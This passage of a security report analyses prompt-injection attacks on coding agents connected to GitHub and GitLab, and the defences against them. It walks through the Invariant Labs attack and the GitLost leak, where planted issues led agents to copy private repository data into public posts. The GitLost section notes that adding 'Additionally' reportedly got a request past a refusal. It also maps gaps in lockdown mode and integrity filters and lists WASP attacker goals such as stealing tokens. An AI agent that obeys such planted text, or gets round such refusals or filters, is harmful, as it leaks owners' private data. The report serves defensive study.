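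Secrets would be safer if an agent reading a public merge request could open only public material, as is the case for Slack agents called from a public channel. An attacker might still influence what the agent wrote, but the agent would have no private data to include, provided its environment held no secrets either. A maintainer would still need to read a stranger's change before trusting the agent's favourable review.

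## GitHub's MCP server: filtering public content by its author

GitHub's MCP server can filter public content by its author, whereas GitLab limits what an agent can reach regardless of whose text it has just read. Lockdown mode, a setting introduced in December 2025, withholds issues and comments in a public repository unless their author has push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code directly. About six months earlier, two researchers had used a stranger's issue to make an agent publish its user's private data.

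### The May 2025 demonstration

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs built the GitHub attack that Willison summarised. They used the MCP server to connect Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. In their test, the user asked the agent only to look at the game's open issues. The attacker's issue then led the agent to copy private data into a public pull request.

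Anyone could then read the name of a private repository, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop requires the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack also depended on the user choosing to always allow the calls or approving them without looking.

The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, and the researchers took its failure as evidence that training alone does not make an agent safe. They also say many ready-made injection detectors miss the attack, but give no figures.

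Milanta and Beurer-Kellner found no flaw in the server's code. They called the problem "architectural" and said that GitHub could not solve it alone by patching the server. Their view is reasonable because the server handles tool calls one at a time. When an agent requests a private file, the server has no way to determine whether the user or a stranger's issue prompted the request. It also has no information about the agent's other tools. But GitHub could still help by changing the server, for example to withhold the stranger's issue from the agent. Invariant also offered the kind of agent security software that its researchers recommended.

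### A token for one repository

A narrower access token would have prevented this attack. Suppose the user gives the agent a token for a single repository, r. The agent can then read

R = {r} ∪ P

In the demonstration, r would be the Pac-Man game, which is public and so already in P. The agent could still have read the attacker's issue and tried to obey it, but it could not have opened any private repository.

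If r is private, the agent can still come across strangers' text in public repositories. To leak anything through GitHub, it would need to write somewhere public, which a token that can write only to r does not allow.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner accept that narrow tokens offer some protection but say they are often too rigid. A developer with 12 repositories would need 12 tokens and have to switch between them. The researchers suggest having software outside the model enforce a rule in each session. The agent can start with any repository, but once it has used a tool on one, the software blocks calls that name another. The user can then keep a single broad token. The rule would need to treat searches separately, because the server's issue search can run without naming a repository. Like a narrow token, the rule also prevents tasks that need two repositories at once.

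On the server's introductory page, GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only the scopes they need and to keep separate tokens for different projects. Only the separate tokens would have helped here, because a scope such as "repo" permits a kind of operation without limiting it to particular repositories.

Even a token for one public repository can give access to private data. According to GitHub's notes on its own code, published on the documentation site pkg.go.dev, only people with a security role can read a repository's security alerts, even if the repository is public. Alerts about exposed passwords can include the passwords themselves. Draft releases and unpublished security advisories are also hidden from the public. To make such a token safe, a user therefore has to limit its permissions too.

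Another option is to remove the agent's ability to write. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* describes a read-only mode that disables every writing tool, even one the user has explicitly requested. In this mode, the agent in the demonstration could not have opened its pull request, but it could still have read the private repositories and leaked their contents through another tool.

### Scanning tool calls for secrets

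In August 2025 GitHub began scanning the tool calls that agents make through the hosted version of its MCP server. If a call involving a public repository contains a password or key that the scanner recognises, GitHub blocks the call by default but gives the user a link to proceed anyway. GitHub presented the feature as a defence against public text that tricks agents into including credentials in their calls.

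The scanner would have checked the pull request in the Invariant demonstration but would probably have let it through, because a salary and a plan to move abroad do not look like credentials. GitHub acknowledged that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". As with GitLab's Gitleaks filter, an attacker might also get a key past the scanner by telling the agent to encode it.

At first the scanning covered only public repositories. GitHub now also applies it to private repositories with its Advanced Security product, even if the owner has not turned on the equivalent protection in the repository's settings.

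### What lockdown mode covers

Lockdown mode is off unless the user or the server's operator turns it on. In its announcement, GitHub listed the tools it affects and what happens when an author lacks push access:

| Tool | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_read:get` | An issue | Error |
| `pull_request_read:get` | A pull request | Error |
| `issue_read:get_comments` | Comments on an issue | Leaves out the author's comments |
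| `issue_read:get_sub_issues` | Smaller issues attached to an issue | Leaves out the author's issues |
| `pull_request_read:get_comments` | Comments on a pull request | Leaves out the author's comments |
| `pull_request_read:get_review_comments` | Comments on particular lines of code | Leaves out the author's comments |
| `pull_request_read:get_reviews` | Reviews | Leaves out the author's reviews |

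File contents are not on the list. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* reproduces a security advisory about a later flaw. It describes an author check in the code for issues and pull requests but mentions none in the code for reading files, so lockdown mode probably does not cover files. This is more serious in an outside project, where the attacker may control every file, than in the customer's own repository, where someone with push access has to accept a stranger's change before it reaches the main branch.

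The list of tools also omits `list_issues`, which lists a repository's issues and suits the request in the Invariant demonstration better than any tool included. In a copy of the source code from January 2026, held by Glama, a directory of MCP servers, `list_issues` returns the full text of each issue without checking the author. With lockdown mode on, an agent would have received an error if it opened the attacker's issue by number, but could have read the same text by listing the issues. GitHub may have closed this gap since. In documentation for its automated workflows, it describes the mode as filtering issues, pull requests, comments, discussions and other items, a wider range than the tools it first announced.

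Together with lockdown mode, GitHub introduced a filter for hidden text, which is on by default. It removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and some text concealed in code blocks before the model receives an issue or pull request. The filter covers several of the hiding places Mayraz used, but has no effect on instructions in plain view. In the January 2026 code, the function that returns an issue calls the filter, but the function that returns the issue's comments does not.

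A user who wants help with bug reports from strangers may have to leave lockdown mode off. GitHub gives issue triage, the sorting of incoming reports, as a reason to disable it, provided the workflow has other safety controls. The user in the Invariant demonstration asked for much the same kind of help.

### Three texts under the rule

pkg.go.dev's *lockdown* (2026) documents the rule. The server treats a text as safe if at least one of these conditions holds:

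- a trusted bot wrote it;
- its author currently has push access to the repository;
- the repository is private;
- the user wrote it.

For example, a company might have a public repository called "shop", and a stranger might own a project called "toolkit". An employee's agent, with lockdown mode on, tries to read three issues.

The stranger wrote the first issue, which is in the shop repository. The agent gets an error because shop is public and the stranger is not the employee, is not a trusted bot and cannot push to shop. GitHub designed the mode to stop this kind of outside contribution.

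A maintainer of shop wrote the second issue, also in shop. The maintainer has push access, so the agent can read it.

The stranger also wrote the third issue, but in their own repository, toolkit. Owners have push access, so under the documented rule the agent can read the issue.

GitHub does not discuss the third case, so this result is an inference from the rule. Source code in another file that Glama stores supports it. The server looks up the author's permission in the repository that contains the text and does not check whether the author has any connection to the user's employer. Anyone can create a public repository and immediately have push access to it, so the rule does not protect against the owner of an outside project.

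The rule can also misjudge text in the customer's own repository. If a maintainer pastes a stranger's error report into a comment, the whole comment counts as the maintainer's. Trusted bots raise the same problem. The original list contained only Copilot, but GitHub later added `github-actions[bot]`, the account that automated workflows use to post. If a workflow repeated the title of a stranger's pull request in a comment, the server would treat the stranger's words as trusted.

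### The permission check fixed in version 1.0.3

The server has to query GitHub to find out whether an author has push access, and this check never worked properly for some users. In *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens*, dsyme reported that the server blocked all public issues, including those by trusted maintainers, when it ran with the temporary token that GitHub gives to automated jobs.

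The server was searching the repository's list of collaborators for the author. GitHub shows that list only to accounts with enough access, and it returned an empty list instead of an error to tokens without that access. With those tokens, the server therefore treated every author as lacking push access. *Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026) replaced the search with a request for one person's permission level. The change appeared in version 1.0.3, which pkg.go.dev dates to 23 April 2026.

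The security firm Aikido rates the old check as high risk and says it could let malicious users bypass the filter. The code makes this unlikely, at least for the error dsyme found. The server treats an author as lacking push access until it finds them in the list, so an empty list blocks text that should get through. Aikido describes no working attack. It also lists every version from 0.0.1 as vulnerable, although the lockdown code first appeared in 0.22.0. The flaw could still weaken security if people switch off a filter that blocks everything.

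kerobbi wrote that the new request works with any authenticated token. Other evidence contradicts this for repositories where the user cannot push. Tanna (2025), in *What level of access do I have on that GitHub repository?*, had already tried the same request on such a repository, and GitHub refused it with a message that it requires push access.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test of lockdown mode in August 2026, more than three months after the fix. The tester tried to read two issues in the MCP server's own public repository, a project the tester didn't belong to. For the first issue, written by someone without push access, the server returned the full text with lockdown mode off and an error with it on. The tester expected to be able to read the second issue because its author appeared to be a maintainer. The server returned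 the same kind of error, because GitHub had denied its request to look up the author's permission.

This test comes close to the third case above, and the result differs from the documented rule:

| Issue | Documented rule | Likely result since version 1.0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's, in the customer's repository | Blocked | Blocked |
| A maintainer's, in the customer's repository | Readable | Readable, if the token can look up permissions |
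| An outside owner's, in their own project | Readable | Blocked by an error, unless the user can push there too |

In practice, lockdown mode keeps most users' agents from opening any issue in an outside project. Classmethod concluded that the mode suits people protecting repositories they help to run, but not people looking into other projects. For example, if a developer asked an agent why a library broke their build, the mode would block the maintainers' explanation as well as any hostile text.

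Depending on this protection would be unwise because it comes from a failed lookup. If GitHub made the lookup work for every user, as kerobbi intended, agents could read the outside owner's issue. The lookup probably already works for an employee who helps maintain an open-source library and can push to it. Any outside owner can also more simply put the instructions in a file.

### Checks that ran as another user

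A second flaw, CVE-2026-48529, affected servers that several people shared. It was present from version 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2. The server created a single object to carry out lockdown checks and gave it the credentials of the first user to connect. When other users connected, the server reused that object and ignored their credentials.

Suppose Alice connects first and Bob second. When Bob's agent opens an issue, the server checks the author as if Alice were asking. The advisory describes three consequences:

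- The server compares the author with Alice when it checks whether the user wrote the text.
- It sees repositories and their collaborators as Alice would, which can produce wrong answers for Bob.
- If Alice's token expires or she cancels it, every check fails for everyone until someone restarts the server.

The first consequence is the one an attacker could most clearly exploit. If Alice has written an issue in a public repository, the server treats it as the user's own text and shows it to Bob's agent, even if Alice cannot push to that repository. This works only if Alice has an account on the shared server and is the first to connect after it starts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 6.0 out of 10 and rates the attack complexity as high.

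The flaw could also have exposed Bob to the owner of an outside project. If Alice could push to the project, the server could use her credentials to confirm that the project's owner had push access too. Bob's agent could then read an issue written by the owner, although the same lookup with Bob's own credentials would have failed.

The third consequence is more an outage than a leak. In the January 2026 code, a failed check produces an error and withholds the text, although the advisory describes the consequence as breaking lockdown protection for all users.

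kerobbi (2026), in *Lockdown mode*, made less of the flaw than the advisory did. kerobbi described it as a mix-up over the user's identity, with no effect on confidentiality and no way round authentication, and noted that people who run the server only for themselves were unaffected. That assessment is fair as far as direct access goes, since the flaw did not let Bob open Alice's private repositories. It leaves out the indirect risk that hostile text reaches Bob's agent, which may then leak Bob's own data. The advisory's test program shows only that two users receive the same object. Neither account reports a real attack.

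GitHub accepted the fix on 29 May 2026. The server now creates a new checking object for each request, using the requesting user's own credentials. It still shares some stored results between users, but only those that do not depend on who is asking, such as whether a given author can push.

### Labels for public and private text

A newer, optional feature lets an agent read a stranger's issue but restricts what it can do afterwards. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how the company worked with GitHub to label the server's results as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. These labels are simpler than the integrity levels in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which depend on who wrote each item.

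Microsoft uses the Invariant attack as its example. The stranger's issue is public and untrusted, and the other repository is private. Once an agent has read both, a rule stops it from posting anything publicly. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish its task without interruption. This avoids the main drawback of lockdown mode, since the agent can still help with strangers' bug reports.

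The server only supplies the labels, so they have no effect unless the program running the agent tracks them and enforces the rule. This fits Milanta and Beurer-Kellner's view that the solution has to involve the agent's own software. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for some of the MCP server's tools. If an action breaks a rule, Copilot CLI warns the user and explains the conflict.

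The labels deal with the outside owner better than lockdown mode does, because the server marks issues and files from any public repository as untrusted, even if the owner wrote them. But it marks releases as trusted because, according to GitHub's notes on the code, only people with push access can publish them. An outside owner has push access to their own project, so the server would apparently mark instructions in their release notes as trusted. If an agent had read only those release notes and a private repository, it would have no untrusted content on record, and the rule in Microsoft's example would not stop it from posting in public.

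## GitHub Agentic Workflows: limits by repository and trust level, and the GitLost leak

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a customer choose which repositories an agent can read and how trusted an author must be before the agent sees their text. GitLab's agents have no equivalent of either limit. On 6 July 2026 Noma Security, the firm that had attacked Docker's assistant through image labels, published GitLost, an attack in which a GitHub agent copied the README, or introductory page, of a private repository into a public comment. Restricting which repositories the agent could read would have prevented the leak, but GitHub allowed all of them by default.

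Like GitLab's flows, the agents run unattended on build machines. A developer describes the task in a Markdown file, and settings at the top specify which event starts a run and what the agent may do. GitHub's software turns the file into a job for GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, the product has been in preview since February 2026 and can run Claude, Copilot, Codex or Gemini. The agent reads GitHub through the same MCP server that offers lockdown mode, and a gateway between the server and the agent filters what the agent receives.

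### Allowed repositories

The `allowed-repos` setting controls where an agent can read. In its May 2026 documentation, GitHub listed three options: all repositories that the agent's access token can read, public repositories only, or a list of names and patterns. The default was all. If t is the token, M(t) the private material it opens and A the allowed repositories, the agent can read

R = (M(t) ∪ P) ∩ A

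GitLab's composite identity does not reduce P, but A reduces both P and the private material the agent can read. If the figures are the same as in the GitLab example and the token can read all 12 of the customer's private repositories, each setting would let the agent read the following.

| Setting | Private repositories | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| `"all"` | 12 | 1,000 |
| `"myorg/*"` (everything the customer owns) | 12 | 5 |
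| `"public"` | 0 | 1,000 |
| One public repository, by name | 0 | 1 |

The second setting stops the agent from reading projects outside the customer's organisation. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for open-source maintainers, suggests it for agents that should read only their own organisation's code. But strangers can still write issues in the customer's five public repositories, and the agent can still read all 12 private ones. The third setting lets the agent read text from anyone on GitHub but gives it no access to private repositories, so it has none to leak.

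*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, says the setting's list limits which repositories the agent can access. GitHub's reference guide is less clear. It says the setting defines which repositories "the guard policy applies to", which could be taken to mean that the agent can read any other repository without a filter.

### Integrity levels

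The second limit addresses content that strangers write in repositories the agent is allowed to read. GitHub gives each item an integrity level based on its author's role in the repository and whether a maintainer has endorsed it.

| Level | What has it |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from branches inside a public repository; everything in private repositories; trusted bots |
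| unapproved | Text by contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Text by anyone else |
| blocked | Text by users on the customer's block list |

The customer sets one of the first four levels as the minimum. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway removes every item below that level from the result and logs the removal. GitHub Next recommends "merged" for agents that review or rewrite code, "approved" for those that update documentation and "unapproved" for those that sort incoming reports.

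If nobody sets a floor, the gateway uses "approved" for public repositories and no floor for private ones. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March announced these defaults, which replaced automatic lockdown mode in version 0.60.0. At first, workflows that signed in as a GitHub App, a kind of account for software, were exempt from the floor on public repositories. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March records the fix.

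The "unapproved" floor is a weak barrier. GitHub's guide for maintainers describes contributors as people who have had a pull request merged before, and an attacker could meet that condition with a typo fix. The guide is also inconsistent about what this floor admits. It recommends "unapproved" for Repo Assist, a workflow that sorts new issues, and says that Repo Assist receives all incoming content. But the floor would remove reports from people with no history in the repository, who file many of the reports that need sorting.

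Private repositories have a different weakness, which is that everything in them counts as approved. If an automated job copies a customer's email or a public issue into a private repository, the outsider's text gets the same trust level as a maintainer's.

### Exceptions for people and labels

A customer can raise or lower the level of particular items. GitHub's reference guide applies the first of these rules that fits:

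1. Text by a blocked user is always refused.
2. An item with a refusal label drops to "none".
3. Text by a user on the trusted list rises to at least "approved".
4. An item with an approval label rises to at least "approved".
5. Anything else keeps its original level.

Maintainers can also let emoji reactions change a comment's trust level. A thumbs-up from a trusted member raises the comment to "approved", and a thumbs-down lowers it, by default to "none". If a comment has both, the thumbs-down takes precedence. Text from a blocked user stays blocked whatever reactions it gets.

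Approval labels let a maintainer read a stranger's bug report and then release it to the agent, which lockdown mode does not allow. However, the documented rule depends on the label, not on who added it. GitHub Next uses "triaged" as an example of an approval label, and Repo Assist adds labels to issues after reading text from outsiders. If Repo Assist could add "triaged", an attacker might get it to label the attacker's own issue, which stricter agents would then accept. Customers should probably allow only people to add approval labels.

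The exceptions for particular users and labels do not apply to the commands that a workflow runs to prepare for the agent. GitHub filters these commands only by floor and repository, and loads the lists of users and labels later. Text by a blocked collaborator, such as one whose account an attacker has taken over, could therefore still reach a preparation step.

### Approval in someone else's repository

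Integrity levels have the same problem with outside owners as lockdown mode's documented rule, because GitHub rates authors by their role in the repository that contains the text. The stranger in the earlier example owns the toolkit repository, so an issue they write there would count as approved.

The risk depends on whether "approved" means approved in one repository or approved anywhere. GitHub Next gives `approved:myorg/web-app` as an example of the tag behind the level, which suggests that approval is specific to a repository. If the customer has allowed only `myorg/web-app`, the distinction makes no difference, because the agent cannot read toolkit.

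If the customer allows all repositories, the gateway has to compare a tag such as `approved:stranger/toolkit` with the agent's minimum. Neither GitHub Next nor the reference guide explains how it does this. If the minimum named only the customer's repository, the gateway would reject the stranger's issue, but it would also reject maintainers' comments in every other repository, so allowing all repositories would achieve nothing. The gateway more likely adjusts the minimum to each repository or ignores the repository's name, and in both cases the stranger's issue passes.

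Raising the minimum trust level would probably not help. Commits on a repository's default branch count as "merged" whoever wrote them, so files in toolkit would have the highest trust level, above a comment by the customer's own maintainer. The strictest example in GitHub's reference guide requires "merged" content but allows all repositories. That combination tightly limits what the agent can read from strangers in the customer's own repositories, but it may admit any file that an attacker commits to their own repository. Only the list of allowed repositories reliably keeps such a file out.

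### Labels as sets of tags

Integrity levels are part of a general method called decentralised information flow control (DIFC). Each piece of data and each agent has two labels. A secrecy label records which private sources the data came from, and an integrity label records how much to trust it. Both labels are sets of tags, so software can check a request by comparing sets.

Write S for a secrecy label and I for an integrity label. An agent may read an item if

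S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent)

where A ⊆ B means that every tag in A is also in B, and ⊇ means the reverse. The agent must already have clearance for every private source in the item, and the item must have at least the trust that the agent requires. For writing, both tests turn round:

S(target) ⊇ S(agent) and I(target) ⊆ I(agent)

The agent may write only to a place that is at least as private as anything it has clearance for and that requires no more trust than the agent has.

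For example, a company's agent might have access to a public repository, shop, and a private one, billing, with the floor set at "approved". Its secrecy label is S = {billing} and its integrity label is I = {approved}, if we leave repository names out of the integrity tags. Public text has an empty secrecy label, written ∅.

| Request | Secrecy test | Integrity test | Result under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
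| Read a maintainer's issue in shop | ∅ ⊆ {billing}: passes | {approved} ⊇ {approved}: passes | Allowed |
| Read a stranger's issue in shop | ∅ ⊆ {billing}: passes | ∅ ⊇ {approved}: fails | Refused |
| Post a public comment in shop | ∅ ⊇ {billing}: fails | ∅ ⊆ {approved}: passes | Refused |

GitHub splits the work between two programs, a guard and a reference monitor. The guard uses GitHub-specific logic to attach the tags. The reference monitor only compares sets of tags, and it works the same way whatever the tags mean. To cover a new source such as the task tracker Jira, GitHub would have to write a new guard but could keep the same monitor.

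GitHub does not enforce the last refusal in the table, the one that would keep billing's contents out of a public comment. GitHub Next writes that the system "tracks (but does not control) secrecy flows", and that integrity filtering therefore "cannot prevent leaks across repos". It plans to add enforcement later.

GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's documentation from April, claims that the gateway's policies also deal with leaks of private data. Each output channel has a list of secrecy tags it accepts, but GitHub matches that list to the repositories the agent can read. If the agent can read one private repository, the channel accepts data from that repository, and if the agent can read everything, the channel accepts everything. A check set up this way blocks nothing the agent can read, because the list doesn't depend on whether the agent's comment will be public.

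### What an agent can write

GitHub puts stronger limits on the kinds of action an agent can take. In GitHub's *Under the hood*, the company starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. The agent therefore has no permission to change anything on GitHub, and its proposed actions go through several stages, which GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out in more detail:

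1. The developer declares every kind of output the workflow may produce, such as one comment. GitHub blocks the rest.
2. While the agent runs, a firewall restricts it to approved domains. Separate containers hold the access tokens, so the agent cannot print them.
3. The agent's proposed comments and pull requests wait in a file.
4. Ordinary software enforces limits on their number and removes recognisable secrets and unapproved web addresses.
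5. A second AI agent examines the proposed output for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the job fails and GitHub posts nothing.
6. A separate job with write permission carries out the approved actions.

This would prevent much of what went wrong elsewhere. An agent that may only add a comment cannot delete issues or change code. It also should not have access to a build token like the one the agent in GitLab's example could print. Removing unapproved web addresses would also interfere with the links and images that carried data out of Slack AI and GitLab Duo.

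A comment that repeats private text gets through the first four stages if it contains no address and nothing that looks like a key. Only the AI check evaluates the comment's meaning. That check uses the same model as the agent and receives the original task's context along with the output, so an attacker's text may be able to influence it too.

### The GitLost attack

Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, public and private.

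The attack has four steps:

1. An outsider opens an issue in a public repository. It looks like a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting, but one of the requests in it is for the README of a private repository.
2. Someone assigns the issue, or an automated rule does, and the workflow starts.
3. The agent takes the requests as its task and fetches the README files of the public repository and the private one.
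4. It proposes a comment containing both, and GitHub posts the comment on the public issue.

The outsider can then read the private file without having had access to it. The data leaves through a feature designed to post comments, as in the leak that rogerace found in GitLab's reviews. Nobody needs to click a link, and no data goes to an outside server.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma ran the test on its own repositories. The private README held only a title and a few words. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that in the same run Noma tried a third repository, which had no README. The README's length matters little, since the agent could have posted a longer file in the same way.

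An outsider cannot normally assign issues, so the attacker has to rely on the organisation to do it. Levi writes that an automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. The attack would be easier in practice if assignment were automatic. The request was in plain view, and a maintainer who assigned issues by hand might wonder why a sales executive wanted a file from a private repository. Levi also says that the attack worked with other triggers.

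### Which guardrail failed

Levi says that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, and that adding the word "Additionally" before the request bypassed them. The model then reframed its answer instead of refusing.

Accounts disagree about what the guardrail was. According to Expert Insights, GitHub Copilot refused the request without the word but complied when the word made the request look like part of an existing task. MCP Directory reproduces the workflow's settings, which list Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and assumes that the word got the output past the separate check on the agent's output. Levi describes a model that would otherwise refuse, which fits the agent's own training better than that separate check.

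Levi tried several variations but does not report how often they succeeded with and without the word. The same model can refuse a request in one run and accept it in the next, so there is only weak evidence that the word made the difference. The leak is much better documented, because Noma published the run and the issue.

The test also provides little evidence of how well the AI check on outputs works. The README contained a few words of placeholder text, with no password or malicious code. To flag it, the checking agent would have had to identify the text as coming from a private repository, which the text alone did not show.

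### Why the integrity floor did not remove the issue

The default floor for a public repository is "approved", so the gateway should have withheld an issue filed by an outsider. Old software probably doesn't explain the failure, because the compiled workflow that MCP Directory reproduces already had settings for both the floor and the allowed repositories, although GitHub filled in their values only when the job ran.

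The issue author's role could explain it. Noma owned the repositories, and if a researcher opened the issue from an account affiliated with them, GitHub would have rated the text as approved and let it through. The test would then show what an agent does with a hostile issue, but not that a stranger's issue gets past the default floor. Levi's claim that an attacker needs no access depends on a stranger's issue getting past that floor.

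The issue may also have reached the agent by a route that the floor does not cover. GitHub's security guide shows the text of a triggering issue going through a cleaning step and then directly to the agent when the run starts. The gateway filters the results of later tool calls. The cleaning step disables HTML tags, removes untrusted addresses and shortens very long text, but leaves ordinary English sentences unchanged. If the floor does not apply on this route, it does not filter the one text that an attacker can be sure the agent will read.

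GitHub's guide for maintainers contradicts this. It says that GitHub filters out untrusted authors' text before the run starts. Repeating the test from an account with no connection to the organisation would show which is correct. Until someone does that, a customer should not rely on the floor to stop the issue that triggers a workflow.

### Settings that would have stopped the leak

Restricting `allowed-repos` to the public repository where the workflow ran, or setting it to `"public"`, would have stopped the leak regardless of how the issue reached the agent. The broader pattern `"myorg/*"`, which GitHub suggests for keeping agents inside a customer's own organisation, would not have stopped it, because the same account owned both repositories.

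A narrower token would have worked too. The permissions in Noma's workflow file covered only its own repository, so the agent must have reached the private repository with a separate token. According to GitHub's guide to tokens, operations across repositories need a separate token, which its creator can limit to selected repositories or open to all of them.

The same guide says that, unless a workflow specifies otherwise, its GitHub tools use a token stored for the MCP server if there is one, then a general stored token, then the built-in token. If a team stores a broad token for one trusted workflow, a second workflow in the repository could apparently use it without any change to its own file. With `allowed-repos` at its default, the second workflow could read everything the token gives access to, even though a reviewer who looked only at the file would see read access to one repository.

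Customers can also watch for such leaks. MCP Directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered it. The gateway already logs tool calls, and a workflow that answers public issues should rarely need to read another repository.

### Product flaw or misconfiguration

Several developers said in comments on Noma's test issue that GitHub was not at fault. MCP Directory quotes one who said the researchers had created a token with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answers the public. Another cited GitHub's advice to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible. Expert Insights also describes the workflow as misconfigured.

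MCP Directory accepts these facts but argues that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it is testing. In its view, what matters is how many organisations have given a broad token to an agent that reads public issues. It guesses that more organisations have done this than have checked whether they have, because using one token for everything is convenient. That is plausible, but nobody has published a count.

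Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), says that a private repository "was never a security boundary", meaning that it worked as one only while every reader was a human employee. This goes too far, because the boundary did keep the outsider from opening the repository, and with a narrower token it would have kept the agent out too.

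As critics rightly note, GitLost needed a permissive token, which GitHub did not create. But GitHub chose the default that let the agent use every repository the token could access. If the default had been only the workflow's own repository, the leak would have required the customer to make two permissive choices, one for the token and one in the workflow, where a reviewer could see it. Customers would have had to list the repositories for workflows that need several, but this is little extra work and is done only once. GitHub had also built labels that recorded where private data came from, but did not yet use them to block public comments.

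### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing its findings, and SiliconANGLE says GitHub knew they would be published. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not updated its documentation with Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories. MCP Directory found no code fix at the time, and the flaw had no CVE number.

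On 11 June, shortly before the disclosure, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could run with the token that GitHub Actions issues for each job. Teams that only need one repository therefore have less reason to create a long-lived token with overly broad access, though those that already have one still need to remove it.

The `allowed-repos` setting still seems to default to all repositories, according to Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a software vendor's guide written after GitLost. The guide recommends the value `current`, which limits the agent to its own repository. GitHub's May documentation did not list that value, so GitHub may have added an easier way to choose the safer setting without making it the default.

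### What enforcing secrecy would add

GitHub's write rule would have stopped GitLost at the last step. To read the private README, the agent would need that repository's tag in its secrecy label. The public comment has an empty label, so the reference monitor would block the agent from posting it. This would work no matter who wrote the issue or how it was worded.

If applied strictly, the rule would also block a lot of harmless work. GitHub Next says an agent can read from a repository only if the agent's label already contains that repository's tag. An agent with permission to read one private repository could never post in public, even in a run where it had read nothing private. GitHub could avoid this by starting each run with an empty label and adding tags only as the agent reads.

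*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a system that takes a similar approach. A gateway tracks one confidentiality level, high or low, for each session. Developers or administrators label each tool with the confidentiality of what it reads and where it writes. The gateway updates the session's level after every call and blocks calls that break its policy.

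Ntousakis works through the attack that Milanta and Beurer-Kellner demonstrated on GitHub's MCP server. The agent lists the issues in a public repository, which makes the session low. The stranger's issue then leads the agent to request a file from a private repository, which is high, so the gateway blocks the request. SAMOS stops the agent before it has any private data to leak, one step earlier than GitHub's write rule would. It would also stop an agent from checking a stranger's bug report against private code, even if the agent would show the result only to its user.

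GitLost would be a slightly different test. If the issue reaches the agent without a tool call, the gateway has no record of a public read. If the agent fetched the private README first, the session would become high, and the gateway would have to stop the leak when the agent tried to post the comment. It could do that only if it identified the comment as public.

Labelling GitHub tools is difficult because the same tool can often handle both public and private repositories, so a single label does not fit. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to report the confidentiality of each result, or splitting it in two. People also have to label the tools by hand and may do so inconsistently. The only evidence for SAMOS is this case study, which does not measure how often SAMOS would block legitimate work.

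GitHub's tags avoid some of these drawbacks. Its guard labels each item automatically, and a tag can name the repository. SAMOS treats two private repositories the same when both are labelled high, so it would let a contractor's agent copy one customer's code into another customer's private project. With a tag for each repository, the write rule would block the copy.

FIDES, a Microsoft research system that GitHub Next compares to its own, applies the rules inside the agent instead of at a gateway. Ntousakis explains that it works at the level of the planner, which chooses the next tool call. FIDES can keep selected tool results out of the planner's memory, and it checks that results have a fixed structure. In a case like GitLost, the planner might receive only the type of issue and the part of the software it concerned, without the request for the README.

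This would let more tasks continue after the agent had read hostile text, but the agent could do less with the text, as would happen in GitLab's two-agent design if fixed fields replaced the written analysis. It would also require changes to the planner. GitHub runs agents from several companies, and a gateway can apply the same rules to all of them without changing their planners.

Ntousakis proposes, as future work, that an agent handling private data could open a separate, low-confidentiality session with another agent when it needs something public. The private session could use what the public session found but could not send private data back. A workflow that answers public bug reports by consulting private code has to move information from private to public, so someone would still have to approve each answer before it was published.

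## Experiments on agents that read text planted by other users

Demonstrations such as GitLost show that agents can obey planted text, but not how often they do. To estimate the rate, researchers plant many texts in a test environment and count how many the agent obeys. The results depend heavily on which model runs the agent and how many tries the attacker gets.

### WASP's copies of GitLab and Reddit

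For *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran their own copies of GitLab and the discussion site Reddit and filled them with pages from the real sites. They tested agents that used a web browser and were logged in as users. The attacker was another ordinary user, who could open issues and write comments but could not change a page's layout or edit other users' text.

In each test, the user gave the agent a simple task, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The page contained a planted text claiming that the agent had to do something else first. The researchers wrote 21 attacker goals, 12 for GitLab and nine for Reddit. On GitLab, the attacker wanted the agent to do things like:

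- delete the user's project;
- make the attacker an Owner of the project;
- create an access token and send it to the attacker's website;
- add a malicious command to a file in the user's repository.

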